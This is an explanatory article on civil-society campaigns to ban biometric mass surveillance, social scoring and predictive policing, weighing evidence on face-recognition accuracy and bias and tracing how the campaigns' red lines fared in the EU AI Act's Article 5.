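# Civil-society campaigns to ban harmful uses of AI, and how their red lines differ from those against catastrophe

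## What have the campaigns asked governments to ban?

Since about 2019, human rights organisations and scholars of AI ethics have campaigned for laws that forbid certain uses of artificial intelligence outright. Their main targets are face recognition in public places, the scoring of citizens and benefit claimants, and software that forecasts crime. They call such a ban a "red line", meaning a limit that nobody may cross, whatever the expected benefit and even if the risk has been reduced. In *AI red lines* (2024), the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 supports drawing one when a technology does not comply with human rights standards, or when its intended use carries risks too high for a society to take, very often at the expense of marginalised groups. These are rights-based red lines. Others have proposed catastrophic-risk red lines, which would forbid AI capabilities, behaviours or uses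 that could cause mass death or loss of human control.

Three organisations lead the best-known campaigns. European Digital Rights (EDRi), which EUbusiness (2021) described as a network of 44 organisations, leads Reclaim Your Face. The global digital rights group Access Now hosts Ban Biometric Surveillance, and Amnesty International runs Ban the Scan. The academics who signed *Ban Biometric Surveillance* alongside organisations include Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, Abeba Birhane, then a doctoral student at University College Dublin, and the professors Luke Stark, Evan Selinger and Woodrow Hartzog.

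### The targeted uses

The campaigns use their own term, biometric mass surveillance, for the indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted use of faces, gait or other bodily data in publicly accessible spaces. EU law uses a narrower term, remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their bodily data with a database, either live or from recordings. A camera system that guesses people's moods or flags odd behaviour without identifying them falls under the campaigns' term but not the legal one. EDRi's *Campaign "Reclaim Your Face" calls for a Ban on Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020) describes an early example in the Italian city of Como. At the urging of the Chinese company Huawei, the city tested a face recognition system for months without a clear legal basis, until the Italian data protection authority asked it to turn the system off.

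Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits in a way that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment. European campaigners use the term more loosely than the popular image of a Chinese city grading its residents, and include software that decides who gets public benefits or who is suspected of cheating. Their standard example is SyRI, a Dutch government system that linked records from several agencies to flag people for fraud investigation, rather than to grade their general worth as citizens. A court in The Hague stopped it in 2020. EDRi and its allies complained that such systems do the most harm to poor, migrant and working-class people.

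Predictive policing uses software to forecast where crime will happen (place-based) or who will commit it (person-based). PredPol, a place-based system that the Los Angeles police used until 2020, marked small squares of the map for officers to patrol. Chicago's police kept a person-based list that scored individuals on their risk of being involved in a shooting.

### How "red lines" entered EU policy

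In June 2018 the European Commission set up a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI and gave it nine months to write ethics guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were to define what nobody should ever do with AI in Europe. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that after several workshops the pair's list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automated identification of people by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

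The High-Level Expert Group on AI softened its red lines before publishing its draft on 18 December 2018. The law firm Freshfields, which took part in the group's workshops, noted that a leaked early draft listed applications that "should not happen on EU-territory" under the heading "Red Lines for the application of AI". In the published draft, the heading was "critical concerns". The group now wanted "proportionate use" of identification techniques, and thought identification sometimes desirable, for instance against money laundering. For scoring within a limited domain, it asked for transparency and, ideally, a chance to opt out. Members had not agreed on how far the items raised concerns. The group did keep one flat prohibition, writing in an earlier chapter that governments should never subject citizens to systematic scoring.

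The final guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, contained neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Metzinger and Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC blamed industry. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry representatives among the 52 experts, 23 of them company employees and the rest from lobby associations, and four specialists in ethics. Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, had got the term removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Metzinger called the process "ethics washing", which he defined in slides on the European Parliament's website as cultivating ethical debate to delay, avoid or replace regulation.

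Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, gives a less one-sided account in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. She points out that the group adopted its text by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views, and that nobody, including Metzinger, used the right to file a dissent. She also quotes passages that come close to setting red lines without using the term. Under these passages, certain rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger conceded this on the slide where he announced the end of the red lines. But the list was meant to name uses that developers had to give up, and such a principle names none and leaves each developer to judge when it applies.

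A section on long-term risk was also reduced to a footnote. In the December draft, it had filled a page and covered artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and general AI that improves itself without supervision and might lose its alignment with human values. The draft described the probability as perhaps very low and the potential harm as very high in some instances. The footnote said that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta report that two members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if these concerns stayed in. Their article is the only source for this claim, and it neither quotes the two members nor says where the claim came from. There is better evidence that the dispute was fierce. Smuha writes that members argued over general AI until the last hour of their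 last meeting, and that they often did not split along the lines of industry, academia and civil society. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström worked with Metzinger on some text near the end, but Häggström (2019) admits in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that none of it was included.

One group considered both kinds of limit together in 2018 but ended up with neither. If Klöver and Fanta are right, it lost the bans because companies objected, and the talk of superintelligence because two prominent ethicists did.

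The term "red lines" stayed in use after the guidelines came out. On the day they were published, Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi sat in the expert group, responded with a post, *Laying down the law on AI*, which urged the Commission to set Europe's red lines itself. In June 2019 the group published a second report, on policy. *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, from ALLAI, an organisation that Dignum co-founded, lists the report's highlights, starting with a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals and later including a call to define red lines in dialogue with stakeholders. Metzinger and Bergmann had listed mass scoring among their uses, and the group recommended banning it within three months of the guidelines.

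### The letters of January and June 2021

By the start of 2021 the Commission was drafting a law on AI, and on 12 January EDRi and some sixty other organisations wrote to six commissioners. The signatories of EDRi's *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021) included Human Rights Watch, the European Disability Forum, the European Evangelical Alliance and a union of app drivers and couriers. They named five uses as examples, and their demands differed considerably from one use to the next.

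1. On biometric mass surveillance they wanted an explicit ban on indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted biometrics in public or publicly accessible spaces. It was to bind police, national authorities and private companies.
2. On borders and migration they objected to supposed lie detectors for immigration applicants, voice analysis to catch cheating in English tests, and prediction tools that feed into deportations. Here they asked for "a ban or moratorium", to last until independent assessors had determined whether the technology complies with human rights standards.
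3. On social scoring and access to benefits, where they cited SyRI and a Polish system for profiling the unemployed, they asked the law to restrict uses that "unduly infringe" on social rights.
4. On predictive policing they wanted a legal prohibition. They argued that neutral-looking data such as postal codes stand in for race, and that people end up under suspicion because of inferences about a wider group.
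5. On risk assessment in criminal justice, meaning tools that estimate whether a defendant will offend again, they asked for "legal limits".

Only the first and fourth of these demands, on biometric surveillance and predictive policing, are plain bans. A moratorium pending assessment means some border technology might still be approved, and a government could meet a demand to stop "undue" infringement with better rules on accuracy and appeal. The summary at the end of the letter is weaker still. It keeps the explicit ban only for biometric surveillance and puts predictive policing with the other three under "legal restrictions or legislative red-lines". Perhaps the weaker wording was needed to get sixty signatures, but it shows that the signatories were already using "red line" for some demands that fall short of an absolute limit. They also asked for marginalised and affected communities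 to have a part in making the law.

The global letter of June 2021 is narrower and stricter. It covers only face recognition and other remote biometric recognition, but applies everywhere in the world. Six organisations drafted it: Access Now, Amnesty International, EDRi, Human Rights Watch, India's Internet Freedom Foundation and the Brazilian consumer institute IDEC. More than 170 organisations backed it at the outset. The drafters rejected the compromise that the January signatories had accepted for borders, writing that "no technical or legal safeguards could ever fully eliminate the threat". A moratorium would allow time for an inquiry, but they regarded the outcome as already clear. Amnesty says the letter was meant to help groups move from demanding a moratorium to demanding a ban.

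The drafters also tried to close loopholes. Their main concern is one-to-many matching, which picks a person out of a crowd or a database, but they include one-to-one checks, such as those that unlock a phone, when these build up large central databases that someone could reuse. They would still ban systems that anonymise the data or process it inside the camera, because these still single people out. They cover software that infers gender or emotion, and they extend the ban beyond streets and stations to schools, workplaces, housing developments and social media. They want courts to refuse the results as evidence in prosecutions, governments to stop buying the technology, and those harmed to receive reparation. They also give separate instructions to investors, trade unions and charitable donors.

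The wording still leaves room for argument about private companies. It bars governments from using these technologies for any surveillance of publicly accessible space, but bars private companies only where the use "could enable mass surveillance or discriminatory targeted surveillance". A shop with a single camera and a short watchlist would surely argue that its use could not.

### Reclaim Your Face and Ban the Scan

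EDRi called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in May 2020. On 12 November, twelve organisations from its network launched the Reclaim Your Face campaign, and 10,000 people signed up within two weeks. EDRi's *10,000 people demand a ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2020) records that Margrethe Vestager, the European commissioner for digital policy, had just said she saw no need for further EU rules on biometrics.

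The coalition's main tool was a European Citizens' Initiative, an official EU petition that the European Commission must respond to if it gathers enough signatures. EDRi's *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together* (2021) gave the target as one million signatures from at least seven EU countries. The Commission registered the initiative in January 2021 as a request for a law to permanently end indiscriminate and arbitrarily targeted uses of biometric data that can lead to mass surveillance or undue interference with fundamental rights. Signature collection began on 17 February.

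Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?* gives the initiative's final count as 78,092 signatures, just under eight per cent of what it needed, so the Commission did not have to give the campaign a formal answer. The initiative had over 43,500 signatures by about 1 April, some six weeks in, according to an open letter that Statewatch (2021) published. Fewer than 35,000 were added in the remaining sixteen months. Almost 30,000 of the signatures were German.

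The organisers attribute the result partly to their choice of method. Reclaim Your Face's closing post, *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (1 August 2022), says that only six of the ninety initiatives ever started had reached a million signatures, and that all six had used targeted advertising on social media. Such advertising relies on the kind of tracking the campaign opposed, so Reclaim Your Face used newsletters, its partners' own followers and some eighty trained volunteers with paper forms instead. This may explain part of the shortfall, but 84 initiatives had not reached the threshold, and the organisers do not say how many of those had bought advertisements. The coalition did grow, from twelve organisations at the launch to 39 in February 2021 and 76 by the end, including a federation of football supporters, Roma and Sinti advocates and a services union.

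Reclaim Your Face nevertheless counts the initiative a success and lists many results. The best supported are those where a member group filed a complaint and a regulator ruled on it. The Greek data protection authority fined the face-search company Clearview AI 20 million euros in July 2022 after a complaint from the member group Homo Digitalis. The Italian authority had imposed a fine of the same amount in March after complaints from individuals and campaign groups. For other results, the campaign can show only that they followed opposition, not that opposition caused them. Karlsruhe dropped a plan for behaviour-analysing cameras after a local hackers' club complained, Serbia withdrew a draft law on biometric video surveillance, and Portugal withdrew a similar bill. The Italian list also includes a moratorium on face recognition in public spaces and a fine against Bocconi University over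 exam-monitoring software, but does not say what the campaign did to bring about either.

The campaign's largest claims are about its influence in Brussels. The organisers say that they "managed to include" a mention of a ban in the Commission's proposal of April 2021. They also credit their work for the European Parliament's non-binding vote for a ban that October, and for the support of both lead negotiators in the Parliament by May 2022. The Commission's position did shift between Vestager's remark in November 2020 and the proposal five months later, but others were pushing too. Statewatch (2021) mentions a letter from 116 members of the Parliament in the same weeks. The only evidence of how much the campaign contributed to the change is its own account, and the claim that it was the "most politically powerful ECI ever" comes from an unnamed insider at an EU advisory committee.

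Amnesty runs its Ban the Scan campaign place by place, starting with New York in January 2021. Thousands of volunteers later mapped the cameras at the city's street crossings to show residents how much of an ordinary walk the police might be able to scan. Amnesty then extended the campaign to Hyderabad in India and, by 2023, to Hebron and East Jerusalem, where it documented Israel's use of face recognition on Palestinians.

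## Why demand a ban rather than safeguards?

Campaigners tend to combine two arguments. The error argument is that identification systems pick out the wrong people, and do so more often in some groups than in others. The surveillance argument is that the systems do harm even when they work, because people may stop protesting or meeting freely once cameras can be used to identify them anywhere. Engineers can address identification errors with better software, so the error argument alone justifies at most a moratorium, and the case for a permanent ban depends on the surveillance argument.

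### How often the cameras are wrong

In an invented example, a police camera scans 100,000 faces in a shopping street, and 10 of them belong to people on the watchlist, the set of faces the police are looking for. The software wrongly matches 0.1% of everybody else, so about 100 innocent passers-by set off an alert. Even if the camera finds all 10 wanted people, only about one alert in eleven is right. The software clears 99.9% of innocent people, but wanted people are so rare in the crowd that false alerts still far outnumber correct ones.

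British police guidance suggests a false alert rate of at most 0.1% for most operations, and recent software does much better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) compared footage of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff with about 180,000 custody photographs. At a setting that police have used on the street, the software recognised 89% of the people it was meant to find. The laboratory estimated one false alert per 5,700 passers-by with a watchlist of 18,000 faces, and one per 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800. In the shopping street, the smaller list would give about nine correct alerts and fewer than two false ones.

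The differences between ethnic groups are harder to interpret. At that setting, only three volunteers set off false alerts: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. The laboratory called the software equitable there because there were too few alerts to establish a difference between groups, but there were also too few to rule one out. At a slightly looser setting, the difference was statistically significant. With 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the estimated false alert rate for Black women was about 1 in 375, well over the suggested limit, while no white volunteer set off a false alert.

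Data from street use point the same way. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the London Metropolitan Police's system falsely flagged ten people, eight of them Black, from September 2024 to September 2025, and that none of the ten was arrested as a result. Ten is a small number, but if a quarter of the passers-by had been Black, the probability of eight or more being Black by chance would be about 1 in 2,400. The software may not be the only cause, since a watchlist with many Black faces will also produce more false matches for Black passers-by.

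The gap is wider in the older software that police use to search the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million custody photographs. Officers submit a picture from a security camera or a phone, and the software returns the photographs most like it. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software for *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) by searching for volunteers who were not in the test database, so every match was false. At one setting, 0.04% of searches for white volunteers returned a false match, against 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The rate for Black women was 9.9%. Such an error puts a stranger at risk because their custody photograph looks similar to the picture submitted.

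A stricter setting removed all the false matches, but the software then missed 8% of the people who were in the database, up from 1%. Police chiefs knew of the problem by September 2024 and ordered a stricter setting. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that they dropped it a month later, after forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias about fourteen months after the police chiefs did. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

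The government responds that people check every match. Under the rules in the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the database test, a trained user and an investigating officer must both look at the pictures and then find other evidence before acting. But Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence, not evidence. Policing Insight, a police trade magazine, cites people's error rates of up to about a third in standard face-matching tests as a reason to trust the software, but these are equally a reason to doubt the people who check it.

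None of this justifies a permanent ban. The Home Office has bought a replacement for the database software, and its *Summary* (2025) of the test results reports settings that combine high accuracy with no significant difference between groups. The episode shows that accuracy depends on the settings police choose, and that they had a reason to choose worse ones. The conclusion that police will always loosen the settings is a claim about institutions rather than software. It could support a long ban, but it would no longer hold if the institutions improved.

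### What remains when the errors are gone

If the camera in the shopping street made no false matches, it would find the ten wanted people without causing wrongful stops or a racial gap in false alerts. But the police would still have searched the faces of 99,990 people whom they had no reason to suspect, and somebody would still decide who goes on the watchlist and where the camera stands. A government could also change the list to get the names of everyone at a demonstration, and a perfect system would be worse than a faulty one in that case because it would identify people more reliably.

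The placement of the cameras is already disputed. Research by the Green politician Zoë Garbett, published by the London Assembly (2026), found that over half of London's deployments took place in areas with a higher share of Black residents than the city's average. The finding is weaker than it sounds, because many London neighbourhoods are above that average and the people in a shopping street may live elsewhere. Even so, better software cannot resolve an objection to where the cameras are placed.

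Hartzog and Selinger make the best-known argument for a ban on these grounds in their 2018 essay, *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*. They think face recognition is uniquely dangerous. People can leave a phone at home, but they cannot easily hide or change their faces. Governments already hold databases that link faces to names, such as driving licence records, and cameras are cheap and everywhere. So it would take little to turn an ordinary camera network into one that identifies everybody.

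Face recognition threatens what Hartzog and Selinger call obscurity. Anyone can see a stranger walk into a clinic or a union meeting, but identifying them takes effort, and most people are safe because nobody makes that effort. Face recognition removes the need for it. In a later article, *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, Hartzog and Selinger argue that consent cannot fix this, because people cannot foresee how today's scan will be combined with others, and those who consent help build a system that also exposes those who do not.

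Their third step is that harmless uses accustom people to the technology. Hartzog argues this in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, adding that American law then speeds the slide towards mass surveillance. On this view, a law that permits only narrow uses is unstable. People unlock phones with their faces, then accept cameras used to find missing children, and then see little new in cameras used to catch shoplifters. This prediction could turn out wrong. Gikay (2026), a legal scholar at Brunel University, observes that campaigners also once opposed ordinary security cameras, which police now regard as indispensable, and takes this as a sign that the fears were exaggerated. Hartzog could cite the same history as an example of normalisation.

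Stark (2019), in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, goes further and argues that the method itself is harmful. To compare faces, software must turn them into numbers and rank them by similarity. Stark argues that societies have long created racial categories by measuring bodies in order to sort them, so face recognition would stay discriminatory even if it were perfectly accurate. In Stark's view, it should be treated like plutonium, with a few tightly controlled uses, perhaps as an aid for visually impaired people, and no place in ordinary life.

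Stark's argument works better against software that claims to read gender, race or character from a face than against software that checks whether two pictures show the same person. The National Physical Laboratory's tests give it some support even in the second case. When testers searched for people who were not in the database, most of the faces the software returned belonged to the same demographic group as the person in the picture. But we would expect the same from any method that looks for resemblance, including a witness looking through photographs. Fingerprint matching also turns bodies into numbers, and few people call it racist for that reason.

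The surveillance argument depends heavily on people changing their behaviour when they think they are watched, and the evidence for this is thin. A recent UN study, cited by Computer Weekly, found that digital surveillance has a chilling effect whether it is real or only perceived. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, more than a third of those aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live face recognition, but what people tell a pollster is a poor guide to what they will do. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) measured behaviour instead, and found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after the 2013 revelations about American internet surveillance. But reading at home is different from marching in the street, and direct measurements of protest attendance are scarce.

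### Necessity and proportionality

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that intrudes on private life must have a clear basis in law and a legitimate aim. It must also show that the intrusion is necessary, including that it works and that nothing milder would do, and that the benefit is in proportion to the harm. Campaigners argue that scanning a whole crowd will always fail the tests of necessity and proportionality, because it treats everyone as a suspect in order to find a few.

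Courts have not gone that far. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff campaigner. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and the force had not done enough to check its software for bias. Safeguards can fix both faults. The police won on proportionality. The judges considered the intrusion on Bridges negligible, since the system deleted the data of anyone it did not match, and they refused to multiply it by the number of other people scanned.

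That refusal matters because the surveillance argument is about harm to public life as a whole, which can't be seen by looking at one passer-by at a time. Adding up the harm does seem odd if it is only a moment's discomfort to each person. The European Court of Human Rights came closer to the campaigners' view in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a case about a man whom Moscow police traced after his peaceful one-man protest on the metro. The court found violations of privacy and free expression and was troubled by the effect on other protesters, but it did not hold that every use of the technology is unlawful. In April 2026 a British court found the Metropolitan Police's policy compatible with human rights.

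### Forecasts that feed on their own records

Predictive policing has an extra fault, because its forecasts help produce the records that later seem to confirm them. Suppose two neighbourhoods, Northside and Southside, have the same amount of crime. Police have patrolled Northside more heavily, so their records show 12 offences there and 10 in Southside.

1. The software reads the records and forecasts more crime in Northside.
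2. The police send their one spare patrol to Northside.
3. The patrol notices and records one offence a day. Southside has just as many, but no officer is there to write them down.
4. The software reads the new records, which now show a wider gap, and sends the patrol back.

After thirty days the records show 42 offences against 10, and the forecast looks well founded.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the idea in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016) by running a published version of PredPol's method on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Surveys suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city, yet the software would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents. This was a simulation, and it used drug offences, which favour the argument because police mostly find them by looking. Victims report burglaries whether or not a patrol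 is near. Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018) that such reports weaken the loop but don't remove it, and that a statistical correction can remove it. In a field trial in Los Angeles, PredPol co-founder P. Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues (2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between days when officers followed the software and days when they followed human analysts.

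The forecasts can also be poor. Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of the news site The Markup obtained 23,631 forecasts that PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, made for the police of Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a later report of the predicted type of crime, a hit rate below half a per cent. They looked only at places that police had not patrolled, so deterrence cannot explain the misses. But the figure has no baseline for comparison. Crime in any one small area on any one day is rare, so a forecast that is nearly always wrong may still beat a guess. In trials with police in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent, George Mohler and colleagues (2015), several of whom had a stake in PredPol, found that the software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as human analysts did. They also found that patrols following its forecasts cut crime by about 7%.

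In *Automated Racism* (2025), Amnesty UK found, largely through freedom of information requests, that 33 British police forces, almost three-quarters of the total, had used predictive systems. Of these, 32 had used them to predict where crime would occur and 11 to assess individuals. Amnesty argues that the systems repeat the racial bias in police records and wants them prohibited, but it did not measure how strong the feedback loop is in any of these forces.

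Most of the case for banning place-based forecasts, then, is that they make errors, and statisticians can partly answer that. Person-based forecasts raise an objection that holds even if they are accurate. Suppose a score correctly predicts that three in ten people with a certain history will offend. Police who act on it still treat the other seven as suspects because of what people like them have done.

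### The case for keeping the technology

A ban on police use of live face recognition would leave some suspects at large, and some people would be harmed as a result. The technology led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, over a quarter of them for violence against women and girls, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The total had passed 2,100 by the time the force published *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. The force reports 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in a year, or about one in 250,000. Gikay adds that a ban also stops anyone from gathering the evidence that good rules need, such as the bias tests that critics now quote.

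It is clearer that the cameras catch people than that they reduce crime. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* describes a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, that led to more than 170 arrests. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year before. The force gave no figure for a similar area without cameras, so the figures don't show how much of the fall would have happened anyway. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force published these numbers without the full evaluation.

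Police scanned about half a million faces in each of two facial recognition trials, one on London's railways and one in Croydon, and each trial produced one false alert. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the railway police spent £320,000 and made no arrests directly from the technology. In Croydon, the police made one arrest for roughly every 2,900 faces scanned. The two trials look equally accurate, so accuracy cannot explain why one was useful and the other was not.

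The best evidence for police use of face recognition comes from the United States. In *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 cities over more than two decades. They found that violent crime and homicide fell more where police had adopted the technology, and found no growth in racial disparities in arrests for violence. But cities chose whether to adopt it, so other differences between them may explain the result. American police also mostly search photographs after a crime, so the study provides little evidence about scanning crowds.

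Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, calls everyday live face recognition "authoritarian, inaccurate, and ineffective in equal measure". It cites a Cambridge study that found no noticeable effect on crime in Essex, where police had scanned 2.5 million people before pausing their use of the cameras. The pause followed a study that found the cameras significantly more likely to identify Black people than others, as Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) interprets the finding differently, saying the software did not falsely match any group disproportionately but was best at recognising Black men who were on the watchlist. If so, the cameras missed white suspects more often, which is unequal treatment even if nobody was falsely matched.

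Campaigners call the technology inaccurate and ineffective as well as authoritarian. The first two criticisms win over people who do not share the campaigners' view of surveillance, but they also make the case for a ban depend on figures that have increasingly favoured the technology. If London's false alerts stay near one in 250,000 and a controlled study finds that the cameras cut crime, campaigners will be left with only the objection that the technology is authoritarian.

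Research could settle some of this disagreement. Police could randomly choose which of a set of comparable streets get cameras, then compare crime on the streets with and without them. Researchers could measure whether fewer people attend announced demonstrations where there are cameras. Whether narrow permissions grow into wide ones is also a factual question, but the cameras may already be in place by the time there is proof. How long to wait therefore depends on whether one is more worried about banning them needlessly or acting too late.

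Other steps would remain in dispute even if everyone agreed on the facts. No experiment can settle how many arrests justify a given loss of freedom to protest, or whether millions of tiny intrusions add up to a large one. For those who regard the ban as a red line in the full sense, the number of arrests does not matter. The British government does weigh arrests, and in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) it chose a statute with specific powers and a new oversight body. This approach could still include bans. PROBabLE Futures (2026), a university project on AI in policing, told the government that accepting independent regulation means accepting that some uses are disproportionate and "so will not be permitted".

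## What did the campaigns win, and have the bans held?

The campaigns' biggest legal success is Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. It bans some uses of live face recognition, predictive policing, social scoring and emotion recognition. Most of the bans are narrower than what the campaigns asked for and what the European Parliament voted for in 2023.

### From the first draft to the final Article 5

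The Commission's draft of April 2021 already banned live recognition by police in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions, and social scoring by public authorities. It put most of the other uses that campaigners wanted banned in a lower tier called "high-risk". Companies may sell high-risk systems, and police may use them, if they meet duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

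In June 2023 the Parliament voted for much wider bans. It removed every exception for live recognition and extended that ban to private companies. The national governments wanted fewer limits on their police, and the two sides settled in December 2023 after three days of talks. The Parliament gave up its full ban on live recognition but kept parts of several other bans.

| Use | What campaigners wanted | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
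|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition in public | Ban for police and companies | Ban for police, three exceptions | Ban for everyone, no exceptions | Ban for police, three exceptions |
| Recognition from recordings | Ban | High-risk | Ban, except for serious crimes with a judge's approval | High-risk, with approval for some searches |
| Predictive policing | Ban | High-risk | Ban on forecasts from profiling, location or past offending | Ban on forecasts about individuals based "solely" on profiling or personality |
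| Social scoring | Limits at first, later a ban | Ban for public authorities | Ban for everyone | Ban for everyone, if the resulting treatment is unrelated or unjustified |
| Emotion recognition | Ban | Disclosure; high-risk for police and borders | Ban for police, borders, work and education | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |

The ban on live recognition still lets police use it where "strictly necessary" for one of three purposes: to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to act against an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack; or to look for suspects in sixteen types of serious crime that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, but in an emergency police may start first if they request approval within 24 hours.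 Until a country passes its own law allowing these uses, the ban there is complete.

The ban on predictive policing applies only when a system forecasts whether someone will offend "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits. A police force that adds another kind of evidence, such as a recent arrest, can argue that its system no longer relies solely on profiling. The ban also exempts software that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime.

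The ban on social scoring applies only if the treatment that follows the score takes place in a context unrelated to the data or is "unjustified or disproportionate". A benefits agency could therefore argue that its fraud scores are relevant and fair. The clearest win is the ban on building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, as Clearview AI did, or from security cameras. Campaigners had not listed this ban in January 2021.

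Two further gaps affect every ban. The Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a company. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, confirms that this exemption covers the prohibited practices too. A camera network that ordinary police also use should not qualify, but an outsider would struggle to find out who uses it. Article 5 also covers only sale and use within the EU, so a European company may still build a forbidden system and export it.

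### Do partial bans legitimise the rest?

EDRi, Access Now, Amnesty and their allies published a scorecard on the near-final law in April 2024. In Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), they called the bans an important signal that the EU was prepared to draw red lines. They also claimed some successes outside Article 5, such as a duty on some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. But they described four of the main bans as partial, which they said was "legitimising these dangerous practices". For example, they thought the Act would lead to the first laws in the EU permitting specific uses of live recognition.

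The coalition also objected that the law left some people unprotected. The law bans emotion recognition in offices but allows it in police stations and at borders, where the person being assessed has less power to object. The coalition argued that none of the bans meaningfully applies to migration, and that police and migration authorities register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database. It thought the law could even weaken existing protections against searches of recordings, because suspicion of any crime might be enough to justify a search.

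In the Act's preamble, the lawmakers accept much of the surveillance argument, including the deterrent effect on public gatherings. They defend allowing live recognition in "exhaustively listed and narrowly defined situations" because they judge that the public interest outweighs the risks in those cases. Weighing benefits against risks is a reasonable way to make law, but a red line in the campaigners' sense is supposed to rule out such weighing.

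Whether the exceptions legitimise anything depends partly on what governments would have done without them. The Act itself does not authorise the police to scan anyone, and before 2025 any member state could have passed a law giving them wider powers. Britain, which the Act does not bind, has scanned millions of faces without a specific statute. By comparison, the partial ban looks much better than no ban.

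Still, the coalition was right that new laws would follow. Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* reports that the Swedish parliament voted in May 2026 to let police use the technology in cases of kidnapping, trafficking, serious crime and threats to life. The list closely resembles the exceptions in Article 5. A government that copies the EU's list can present a new surveillance power as compliance with a ban, which is hard if the ban has no exceptions. Sweden might have legislated anyway, so its law supports the coalition's claim but doesn't prove it.

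### How the Commission reads the bans

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission published its interpretation of them, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding. The EU's courts may disagree with the guidelines.

Some of the Commission's readings of the bans favour the campaigners. The Commission thinks a welfare agency breaks the ban on social scoring if it estimates the risk of fraud from irrelevant facts, such as a person's social media activity or their spouse's nationality. This would ban some systems like SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, but not one that used only relevant financial records. The Commission also reads the safety exception for emotion recognition narrowly, so employers can't use it to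 justify monitoring staff for burnout.

Other readings of the law confirm the gaps. Software that forecasts where crime will happen generally falls outside the predictive policing ban, because it does not assess a particular person. PredPol, the American patrol-mapping software, would therefore normally be legal in the EU, even though the feedback loop campaigners object to is clearest in place-based systems. A shop that scans customers for known thieves does not break the live recognition ban, which covers only law enforcement. Data protection law still applies, and often forbids the practice.

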